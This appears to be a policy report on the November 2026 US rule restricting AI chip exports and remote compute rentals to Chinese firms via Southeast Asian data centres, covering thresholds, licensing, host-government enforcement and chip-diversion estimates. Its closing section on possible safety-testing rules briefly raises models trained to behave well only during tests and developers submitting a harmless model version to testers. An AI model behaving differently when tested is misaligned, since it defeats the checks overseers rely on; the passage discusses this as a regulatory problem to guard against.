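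The requirement also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company indirectly, for example through a cloud reseller. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers. In the hard-drive case, it would no longer be enough to identify the customer as a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors, because the requirement depends on who the company's ultimate parent is.

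These checks could help prosecutors in Singapore. Before November, a supplier had little reason to ask who would rent the servers, so a buyer could stay silent about Chinese tenants without lying. A supplier now has to ask, and a false answer given in Singapore could be fraud under section 424B of the Penal Code. Some remote use may therefore lead to the kind of fraud case that Singapore already prosecutes, without any change in its law.

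BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from other customers'.

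It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the chips used by different customers. The rule's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while its explanation of the new control refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s in the same data centre, they would exceed the threshold together, but none would come close to it alone. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate Chinese customers from others suggests that the firm reads the threshold as a total for all Chinese customers. It also considers the aggregation method a key issue for companies to raise in their comments.

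#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same security threat. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations and the Singapore e-commerce group Sea Limited as examples of businesses that could benefit.

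The exception makes sense as policy, since TikTok can hardly run without recommendations and BIS is worried about models with military uses. It will be difficult to police, however, because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, also trains language models and could use the same kind of chip for both purposes. To rely on the exception, a data-centre operator would have to get a statement of purpose from its customer and have a way to check it, such as a right to inspect the software.

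#### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Only these existing services have the extra time, although Garekar reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days.

Operators must have the licence by then, so an application in late January might not be enough. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", a vaguer threat than a fine. An operator with a full set of working chips might carry on without a licence and accept that risk. But it would eventually need spare parts and newer chips, and its lenders and other customers would have to accept the same risk.

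The comment period ends four weeks before the deadline, so operators who think the threshold is too low will have to apply for licences or drop customers without knowing whether BIS will raise it.

### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second by Nvidia's specifications, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips. At eight chips to a server, a data centre could rent up to 94 servers to a Chinese company without a licence under this part of the rule.

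Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. The B200, the chip in ByteDance's Malaysian project, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so a data centre could supply 333 of them before reaching the threshold. Weaker chips also count towards the total. The main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and 2,500 chips at that level would reach 12,000,000.

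The best-known cases of remote use in the region were all well above the threshold.

| Case | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive developer, Malaysia, 2025 | About 2,400 (model not reported; assumed to be H100s) | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips (assumed to match the B200) | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

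A developer that stayed under the threshold could still do substantial training. A TPP of 12,000,000 corresponds to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training programs do not keep chips fully busy, but at 40% of that speed, the developer could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double both figures.

DeepSeek reported that it needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the language model it released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with similar computing speed but slower connections between chips. At that rate, 94 servers of H100s could train a model like V3 in a little over five months. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power to train a model that was among the best in the world two years ago.

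It leaves much less room to train the largest current models. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, which is longer than any company would wait. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs of that size to the government.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much in total, so a developer can do more by renting for longer. It could also rent 94 servers at each of five unconnected data centres and train a different model, or run a different experiment, at each. Training one large model across all five would require constant communication between them, which would probably make them linked. To detect the split rentals, a host government would need customer lists from all five operators, since each operator would see only a customer below the threshold.

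### Licences for five countries

The second requirement depends on location. AI chips now need a US licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS found an "unacceptable risk of diversion". This requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so it covers even a Malaysian bank ordering a single H100 server for its own use. Transfers within these countries also need a licence. If a Malaysian-owned company in Johor sells used AI servers to another Malaysian-owned company there, it needs permission from the US government but not from Malaysia's.

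The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam. It left out the Philippines, but the commerce secretary can designate more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If resellers moved from Johor to Manila, the United States could therefore quickly extend the rule to the Philippines.

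Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier meets certain reporting conditions. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that YTL, a Malaysian company, would need. The exemption does not cover the requirement for data centres with Chinese customers, so Amazon would face the same threshold as YTL if it rented 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese AI developer.

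BIS evidently trusts American companies more because it can punish them at home. This makes some sense, since BIS can inspect company records more easily in Seattle than in Kuala Lumpur. But American ownership did not prevent the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which US prosecutors accuse the company's co-founder of arranging the diversion.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS called its control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that predate the rule and have remote users from China.

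According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concluded that, until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. It considers that the new rule substantially narrows this freedom but does not end it. Chinese companies can still rent computing capacity below the threshold.

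Wiley's argument is strong for a data centre that rented out chips it already had, but weaker for the company that supplied them, because an opinion about selling computing time does not settle whether a supplier could ship hardware knowing who would use it. BIS's May 2025 warning covered some such shipments, but not those for ordinary commercial models.

The 90-day period also weakens BIS's argument. If the existing services had all been illegal, it would be strange to let them run until February while their operators applied for licences. BIS also reportedly accepted ByteDance's Malaysian project, at least temporarily, when it became public in March 2026.

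The answer matters to companies in Southeast Asia that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 or 2025. If BIS is right, some of them may have dealt in illegally exported chips, and they could face penalties or an Entity List designation for business that they and their lawyers thought was lawful. The answer matters less to their governments, because BIS directed its warning at countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule.

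### The warning to host governments

BIS said it would be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It would consider these consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country into the United States
- new licence requirements for AI chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export-control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved in the evasion

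Import restrictions would be the most serious for a country like Malaysia, because they could hurt factories that have nothing to do with AI. The last item is the easiest for BIS to use and the least like a punishment of the country. BIS used it against Megaspeed and six other companies four days after the rule took effect.

The warning ties a country's chip supply to its government's conduct. Before November, a Malaysian-owned data centre could generally buy AI chips without a US licence, whatever its government did about smuggling. It now needs a licence from BIS, which weighs the risk of diversion, and a country that never investigates suspicious exports will look riskier than one that does. If a government's enforcement record is bad enough, the United States can penalise the whole country, which could cut off supply to companies that have broken no rules.

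International law still does not oblige Malaysia or Singapore to enforce the US rule, but they may choose to help because refusing would be expensive. BIS can also pressure them at a lower cost to American business than a complete ban, since American cloud companies can keep building in these countries while local ones wait for licences.

BIS weakened the warning by not defining "tolerate". A government that knowingly protected a smuggling ring would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether Malaysia tolerates evasion by having no law that makes data centres disclose their users, or whether Singapore does by refusing to prosecute companies that evade US controls without deception. If the United States wants Malaysia to pass a customer-disclosure law, it would do better to ask for one. An undefined threat gives a nervous government a reason to appear active, for example by sending notices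 to data centres, but little guidance on what would be enough.

Southeast Asian governments may also doubt the threat, because they watched Washington issue the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandon it four months later. They could reasonably wait to see whether this rule lasts. But the controls may become stricter, since US lawmakers were trying in November to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

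### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the US rule. He called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Johari presented compliance as a duty of operators that want American chips, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). On that view, the US rule is a condition of buying those chips, and an operator that used only Chinese chips could ignore it. His position sounds like a reversal for a country that recognises only UN sanctions, but it did not commit Malaysian officials to enforcing anything.

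Johari himself was not yet clear about the US requirements. He said Malaysia was asking the US Embassy and trade representatives about licensing and about data-centre services to third parties, and that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. BIS had already made the text public when he spoke, and the rule took effect the next day.

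BIS wrote that the duty to get a licence for a later change of use falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". At a site where one company owns the building, another owns the servers and a third resells computing time, several of them might fit that description, and nobody will apply if each assumes that another will.

Most of the 117 projects have yet to buy their chips. Mustaffa reported that Johari put their combined maximum electricity demand at about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity that industry participants estimate Malaysia has now. Developers may never build much of this, and many of the servers would not need AI chips. Even so, with so much capacity planned, a licence requirement for future chips would worry Malaysia more than an investigation into old ones.

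Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that anyone alleging it would have to produce shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. His ministry had started checking with customs five days earlier. Manifests are a fair requirement for prosecution but too much to require before starting an inquiry, because customs officers are among the people best placed to find them.

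Singapore responded within hours of the announcement on 16 November. Its digital development ministry and its energy and trade ministry said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities. Garekar reported that they were also "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

That last phrase probably refers to the exemption for American companies. Garekar described the result as a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore presumably wants some of its own companies to be exempt too. It has more to offer in return than its neighbours do, including prosecutions already under way against eleven defendants.

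The ministries defended Singapore as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). They said the country does not condone companies using their association with it to circumvent or violate other countries' laws, including export controls. A similar statement by the home affairs ministry that month had covered only companies that used "fraud or dishonest practices". The joint statement dropped that limit, so its disapproval extends to companies that evade US controls without lying.

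But the ministries promised action only "against those who flout our laws". Singapore's legal position has not changed. The wider wording is a signal to the US government, and perhaps to companies that value the Singapore government's goodwill.

### Thailand and Indonesia

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, expected the rule to have a limited impact, but its forecast was conditional (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). Researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) were more worried. They examined 42 data-centre projects, worth about 750 billion baht, that the Board of Investment had approved between 2024 and 2026.

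TDRI counted at least two projects with Chinese parent companies, worth more than 95 billion baht, Bangkokbiznews reported on 4 December. These could still go ahead with construction, but BIS would probably refuse them advanced chips, so they might have to shrink, switch to other work or close. Another 17 projects, worth more than 322 billion baht, belonged to Thai companies and their partners, which would have to pay for a licence for every batch of chips and for systems to check their customers. American-owned projects would only need to send monthly reports, and TDRI warned that a few large American companies could end up controlling the Thai market.

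Both assessments can be true, because data centres employ few people directly and import their most expensive equipment. A cancelled project could therefore be a disaster for its owner but barely show up in national economic statistics.

TDRI found Chinese parents behind at least two of 42 approved projects, but more detailed Board of Investment data showed ten. If policy researchers could miss most of the Chinese owners on a list that short, a data-centre operator will have trouble tracing the owners of hundreds of customers. The Board of Investment apparently has ownership information that would help Thailand police the rule if it wanted to.

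In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a Thai industry source said that a customer renting a cluster of chips in Thailand could pass the capacity on to a user in a restricted country, so operators would need to know who owns the customer, who finally uses the chips and for what. The source expected operators to spend more on staff and verification systems, and to earn less if they had to turn customers away. Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might switch to Chinese-made chips, which would let them stay in business beyond most US controls.

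TDRI also listed risks that would not appear in a company's accounts. Thailand might reserve electricity and water for data centres that then lack chips, and China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other raw materials. The second risk applies to any host government that cooperates too visibly with the United States. TDRI advised developing smaller AI models that need less expensive hardware. That could reduce Thailand's dependence on American chips, but it would not help the data centres already under construction.

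Thailand has made no known official commitment to enforce the rule, and Indonesia has given no known official reply at all. The rule matters to Indonesia because the cluster that INF Tech used in Jakarta was about seven times the threshold. If INF Tech or another Chinese company was still renting it when BIS published the rule, the operator has until 17 February to get a licence or reduce the service.

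### Project finance

Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled before the rule. They did not name the projects, so it is impossible to check that share or to tell how many deals have resumed.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital had "not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expected funding to be harder to find for projects that relied mainly on Chinese tenants or could not show how they would follow the US rules. Johor's property business, in which Tan works, has an interest in keeping the market calm, but his view fits the way lenders assess these projects.

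Banks lend against a data centre's expected rent. If the main tenant is a Chinese AI company, that rent now depends on a US licence that BIS could refuse. The threshold is low relative to a large data centre's capacity. If a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, the threshold of 94 servers amounts to less than 1 megawatt before cooling. A developer planning a 50-megawatt data centre for a single Chinese AI tenant could fill less than a fiftieth of it with H100s before needing a licence to serve that tenant.

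Others expected larger losses. A former manager of a Malaysian project, now based in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future data-centre capacity companies had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some of that capacity was speculative. The former manager said operators had reserved electricity early to lock in its price, expecting profits to outweigh any penalty for not using it. Cancelling such a reservation costs far less than abandoning a half-finished building. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, also expected the US measures to reduce demand for AI computing in the region, with Malaysia affected most, according to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

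Projects with American tenants should find it easier to borrow, because their tenants can bring in chips without a licence. Industry sources also told Mustaffa that data centres with existing customers and a wider range of services could be less exposed. Johari said he did not know how the rule would affect individual companies' financing. Lenders will want to see how BIS decides the first licence applications before they treat the rule as clear, though Johari may be right that clear rules will eventually reassure investors.

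## Arguments over whether host governments can be relied on

To police who trains AI models on its territory, a government needs five things:

- legal power over how people use AI chips, as well as over exports
- knowledge of data centres' customers and those customers' owners
- staff who can check what companies declare
- an interest in enforcing the rules
- penalties that cost offenders more than they gain

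No government in Southeast Asia is known to have all five. Singapore comes closest, with long prison terms and a record of prosecutions, but it has no known power over a company that rents out chips honestly. The United States also lacks some of the five, particularly staff.

### Powers, staff and penalties

The lack of power over how chips are used is a serious gap, because renting is one of China's main sources of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. Most of that came from domestically made chips and from chips that Chinese companies rented through the cloud, and smuggled chips made up a smaller part. Even if Malaysia and its neighbours had stopped every smuggled server, Chinese developers would still have had access to rented chips.

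Malaysia's plans to amend the Strategic Trade Act would probably not close this gap. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes proposals that would let port, marine and aviation officials enforce the Act and strengthen officers' power to examine documents and digital data when they inspect goods. An officer could use that power to check whether a crate contained AI chips, but probably not to ask a data centre who was renting them.

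Singapore encourages companies to know their customers and screen end users, according to Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*. Careful exporters will follow that advice, but police could not use it to obtain a data centre's customer list.

In MITI Malaysia's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a presentation for a seminar in Singapore, the ministry's export-control office acknowledged that job rotation made it hard to keep expertise. It also reported trouble coordinating agencies and using customs data for enforcement. Most governments have these problems, but AI servers are harder to recognise than many other controlled goods.

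Malaysia might not need many inspectors, though. With 55 data centres operating, a team that spent a week at each could visit them all in a little over a year. The team would need someone who could tell a working server from a dummy and someone who could read a customer contract.

US officials could not do this work for every host government. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would slightly more than double the unit, from 299 positions to 669.

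The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of controlled products in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. If BIS had 12 such officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or two to three a week. There is no known count for Southeast Asia.

Even in China and Hong Kong, officers check less than 1% of the items that the United States exports there each year, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported (Commerce OIG, 2026). This low rate would matter less if officers chose their targets well and export enforcement agents followed up on what they found. But those agents had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

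US penalties rose from US$16 million in 2024 to US$324 million in 2025. Kessler said too many companies had previously treated export controls as a cost of doing business. Peters, a BIS enforcement official, still considers the financial penalties in US law too low to "punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

Malaysia's fines are much lower. Suppose a company buys US$100 million worth of servers and resells them in China for US$150 million, making US$50 million before other costs. That markup is at the low end of the range in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. At that rate, Malaysia's maximum company fine of RM20 million (about US$5 million) has an expected cost of only US$1.25 million.

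Singapore's courts can impose prison sentences and order confiscation, which could change that calculation. But the offender has to be within the courts' reach, and most of the people under investigation in the Megaspeed case have stayed out of Singapore.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Nobody has an exact count of the chips smuggled into China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that around 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

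Epoch combined two methods to reach this figure. In the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the volumes they handled. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. It based its central figure partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

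The diversion cases on Epoch's list add up to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Four entries linked to Southeast Asia make up about 95% of that: the Supermicro scheme, Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming. Most of the allegations are unproven. The Megaspeed entry relies on reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch allowed that none may have gone to China.

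Malaysian officials could have found another warning sign in published trade data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures seldom match exactly, because they may classify goods differently or disagree about where the goods came from, but a gap of US$3.2 billion needs explaining. Most of that period came before Malaysia's permit requirement began in July 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the permit works.

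C4ADS (2026), a research group, used trade and corporate records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about US$13.4 million in total, but C4ADS counted just the chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed AI servers labelled as office computers. It recommended checks on end users after the sale and sustained coordination between BIS and governments in the region, which would require those governments to be willing to help.

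### The case against relying on them

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa reported that the total covered 86 projects. MITI both promotes investment and administers the Strategic Trade Act, so a single ministry faces the conflict between attracting this money and questioning the industry's customers.

The same investment also gives Malaysia a reason to enforce the restrictions. The United States was its largest foreign investor over those nine months, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Many of the planned data centres would be worth far less without American chips. Malaysia might lose more by endangering its chip supply than by turning away some Chinese tenants.

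Chinese customers are nevertheless a large share of demand. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, wrote that Chinese firms dominate the region's market for rented computing power. Low (2026), in *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, reported that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for themselves, compared with 48% in the United States. Most operators in the region therefore depend on tenants. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) put the share of regional capacity with Chinese links at about 32–63%, a wide range that makes it hard to tell whether Chinese customers are a large minority or a clear majority.

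Host governments cannot keep Chinese customers for long just by ignoring evasion. Chinese developers rent chips in Johor largely because they cannot buy the same ones for use in China. If the United States cut off new supplies, the data centres would gradually lose their main attraction. The chips already installed would remain useful for several years, however, so the threat of a cutoff may not deter a minister who expects to leave office before then.

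Governments in the region also want to stay neutral. The Eco-Business opinion article *The US-China AI chip war* described two dilemmas they face, which are whether to align their technology with one of the great powers and how to prevent the illegal diversion of chips. A government can treat smuggling as ordinary crime, since the smuggler has usually lied to customs or a supplier. Staying neutral about renting out compute is harder, because the US may object only that the customer is Chinese.

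Malaysia could avoid that problem by requiring data centres to identify every large customer, American or Chinese. The United States could then decide which customers required a licence. Beijing would understand the law's purpose but would find it harder to call the law discriminatory.

The timing of Malaysia's actions is harder to defend. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Tengku Zafrul said he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten regulation. But the export permit and the notice to data centres about Megaspeed each came soon after a US move or the threat of one. More than 20 months after the US request, Malaysia still had to ask the United States who was importing the chips.

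A government that acts only under pressure can still help enforce the restrictions if the pressure continues. Singapore is also a partial exception to the pattern of acting only under pressure, since an anonymous tip prompted its server investigation.

### The case for relying on them

Only the host government can search a data centre, seize its servers and arrest its manager. BIS's June 2025 check at Megaspeed was voluntary. If BIS cannot complete a check, the exporter may be unable to keep shipping, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. The threat of lost shipments is effective against a customer that wants more chips, but much less so against a shell company that has already received its last order.

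Local police can also be harder to fool than a visiting official. In the Supermicro case, police with a search warrant could have brought a technician to examine the dummy servers and questioned the warehouse staff separately.

These powers matter only if governments use them, and Singapore is the only government in the region known to have charged anyone over AI servers. US prosecutors brought the Supermicro case with no publicly known help from the host country, which shows that such help is not always needed.

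Trading hubs also need a clean reputation. After BIS announced the November rule, Singapore said in a statement quoted by Ang, "We take our international reputation seriously." Companies send valuable goods and money through Singapore because they expect its courts and customs officers to be honest. A few profitable smuggling businesses would not be worth losing that trust.

BIS placed Singapore under the same licence requirement as Indonesia, even though Singapore has brought prosecutions and Indonesia has no known prosecutions. Indonesia could reasonably conclude that prosecutions do not lead to better treatment. If the United States now gave Singapore's companies easier access to chips, neighbouring countries would have a reason to copy Singapore.

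Washington's greatest advantage is its control over the supply of chips. By 1 December, Nvidia had told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool*. Chinese suppliers could not easily make up the difference. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A host government that wants a large AI industry therefore has a strong reason to satisfy Washington.

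But the United States has repeatedly changed what it wants, and not only with the Diffusion Rule. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July. In December 2025, it announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* noted. Malaysian officials who had spent 2025 trying to stop H200s from reaching Shanghai would then have seen the United States allow their sale to China.

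Host governments can be relied on more to stop chip smuggling than to restrict compute rentals. Their police already know how to investigate smuggling, but stopping a lawful rental would require a new law, which the government would pass mainly to serve a US policy that might change.

### Alternatives to host enforcement

The United States could rely less on host governments by putting more of the work on suppliers, chip makers or data-centre operators.

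| Alternative | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by the seller's government | Restricted buyers and users named in an application | False declarations and unreported changes after delivery | Suppliers and operators; the host for compulsory inspections |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that have moved or stopped responding | Who is using the chips, and for what | Chip makers and owners; the host for finding missing chips |
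| Mandatory customer disclosure | Large customers, including remote ones | Hidden owners, false names and chips that nobody declared | The host government and operators |
| Negotiated terms | Whatever the agreement lets officials check | Companies and activities that the agreement does not cover | Both governments and the approved companies |

Licensing lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) question buyers before the chips arrive, when buyers have the most reason to answer. But it is slow, and BIS reports that it took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. At that pace, a data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the November rule's threshold would have to apply by 17 December 2026 to get an answer by the February deadline. BIS may take longer once it has to handle ordinary chip sales to five more countries. Buyers can also lie on a licence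 application as easily as on a supplier's form, so someone still has to visit the site.

Location checks could replace some of those visits. In one design, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server. A round trip by fibre to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and smugglers could not shorten that time.

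Dummy servers would fail this test because they would have no working chip to sign the number. The test could also have helped settle what happened to Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted GPUs. But chips in storage cannot respond, so officials would still have to look for any chips that did not respond. Chips without the feature might also need replacing. The method would not have helped in the hard-drive case, because those chips never left Malaysia.

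Mandatory customer disclosure would have been more useful in that case, if the law had covered ultimate owners. It has also become easier to introduce, because the November rule already gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their customers, and a host government could require a copy of what they find. The government would need to check a sample of these reports, since an operator that helped a customer hide its nationality would be unlikely to report it accurately.

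The US arrangement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) combines several of these methods. Since 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies and approved companies have been able to receive AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Unapproved companies in the UAE, including government-owned ones, still need a licence. BIS considers each company's record and ability to comply. It also has an export control officer in the country.

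The United States trusts Emirati companies more if they become US companies. BIS approved two Emirati AI companies on the condition that they do so by 6 April 2027. If they miss that deadline, they will have to apply to keep their approval. Approved companies also remain subject to controls based on how the chips are used, so they would presumably still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese developers.

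Singapore might be able to negotiate an arrangement like the UAE's, but Malaysia would find it harder. The UAE is a major US defence partner with investments of more than US$1 trillion in the United States. Malaysia has less to offer and would risk its neutrality by accepting American approval of individual Malaysian companies. The UAE arrangement also still relies on the host government. BIS justified it partly by praising the UAE's export controls and the cooperation of its authorities.

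Location checks would reduce the need for host governments' help more than the other methods would, but only for finding chips. To learn who is using the chips, US officials would still depend on operators' honesty or on a government that could inspect the operators' records.

### Rules requiring proof of safety

Governments might one day require developers to prove that a large AI model is safe before they train it, or at set points during training. Part of the enforcement system for chip controls would carry over to such a rule, because officials would still need to know where the chips were and who was renting them. But a customer's nationality would no longer be enough to decide whether a training run was allowed, so officials would also need to know the run's size, its purpose and the results of any tests.

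The size is the easiest of these to find out. A safety rule would probably apply to the total number of operations in a run, unlike the November rule's threshold. Officials could estimate that total from the type and number of chips and how long the customer used them, which operators already record for billing. At 40% of its top 16-bit speed, ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200s could perform 10^26 operations, the old US reporting threshold, in about 36 days. A host government would also have to catch developers who split a run between data centres or moved a half-trained model to another country.

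It is harder to establish what a cluster is used for. BIS's exemption for recommender systems already raises this problem with some customers. A safety regulator would face it with every large customer, because the same cluster can train a new model one week and run an old one the next. Electricity use and traffic between the servers might offer clues, but the regulator would probably need the developer's own logs.

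Checking the tests would require skills that customs and fraud officers do not have. Someone would need to decide which dangers to test for, run the tests and judge whether the developer had trained the model to behave well only during tests. The regulator would also need to confirm that it was testing the right model. A developer could submit a harmless version while continuing to train another, much as the broker in the Supermicro case showed a US officer dummy servers. One safeguard would be to record a digital fingerprint of each version saved during training and compare these with the fingerprint of the model the testers received.

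Host governments would also have to act much faster. The developer in the hard-drive case finished its work in Malaysia in about three months, while Singapore's server case had still not gone to trial 21 months after the first charges. A slow prosecution can still deter smugglers, but it cannot stop a dangerous training run, and a developer can send a finished model abroad in hours. Governments would need the power to pause a run on reasonable suspicion and a way to compensate the developer if the suspicion proved wrong.

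Neutral countries might find a safety rule easier to accept than the current US controls, because it could apply equally to all developers, including Chinese and American ones. Singapore and Malaysia already accept obligations shared with other countries, such as those under Resolution 1540. But American companies might object to Malaysian inspectors examining their most valuable models, and enforcing the rule through the supply of US chips would depend on US support for it.

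Host governments could also be more tempted to ignore violations of a safety rule than violations of the US controls. Enforcing the US controls strictly mainly risks losing Chinese customers, while enforcing a safety rule strictly could drive away any developer in a hurry, including the American companies that might otherwise replace the Chinese ones. The rule would work better if neighbouring countries adopted it together, so that a developer could not avoid a test in Johor by moving to Batam, the Indonesian island near Singapore.

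An international body could run the tests. Malaysia would only need to keep a register of large training runs, let inspectors confirm that it was complete, and cut the power if a developer refused to stop a run. Even then, Malaysia would first need a law requiring data centres to identify their customers.
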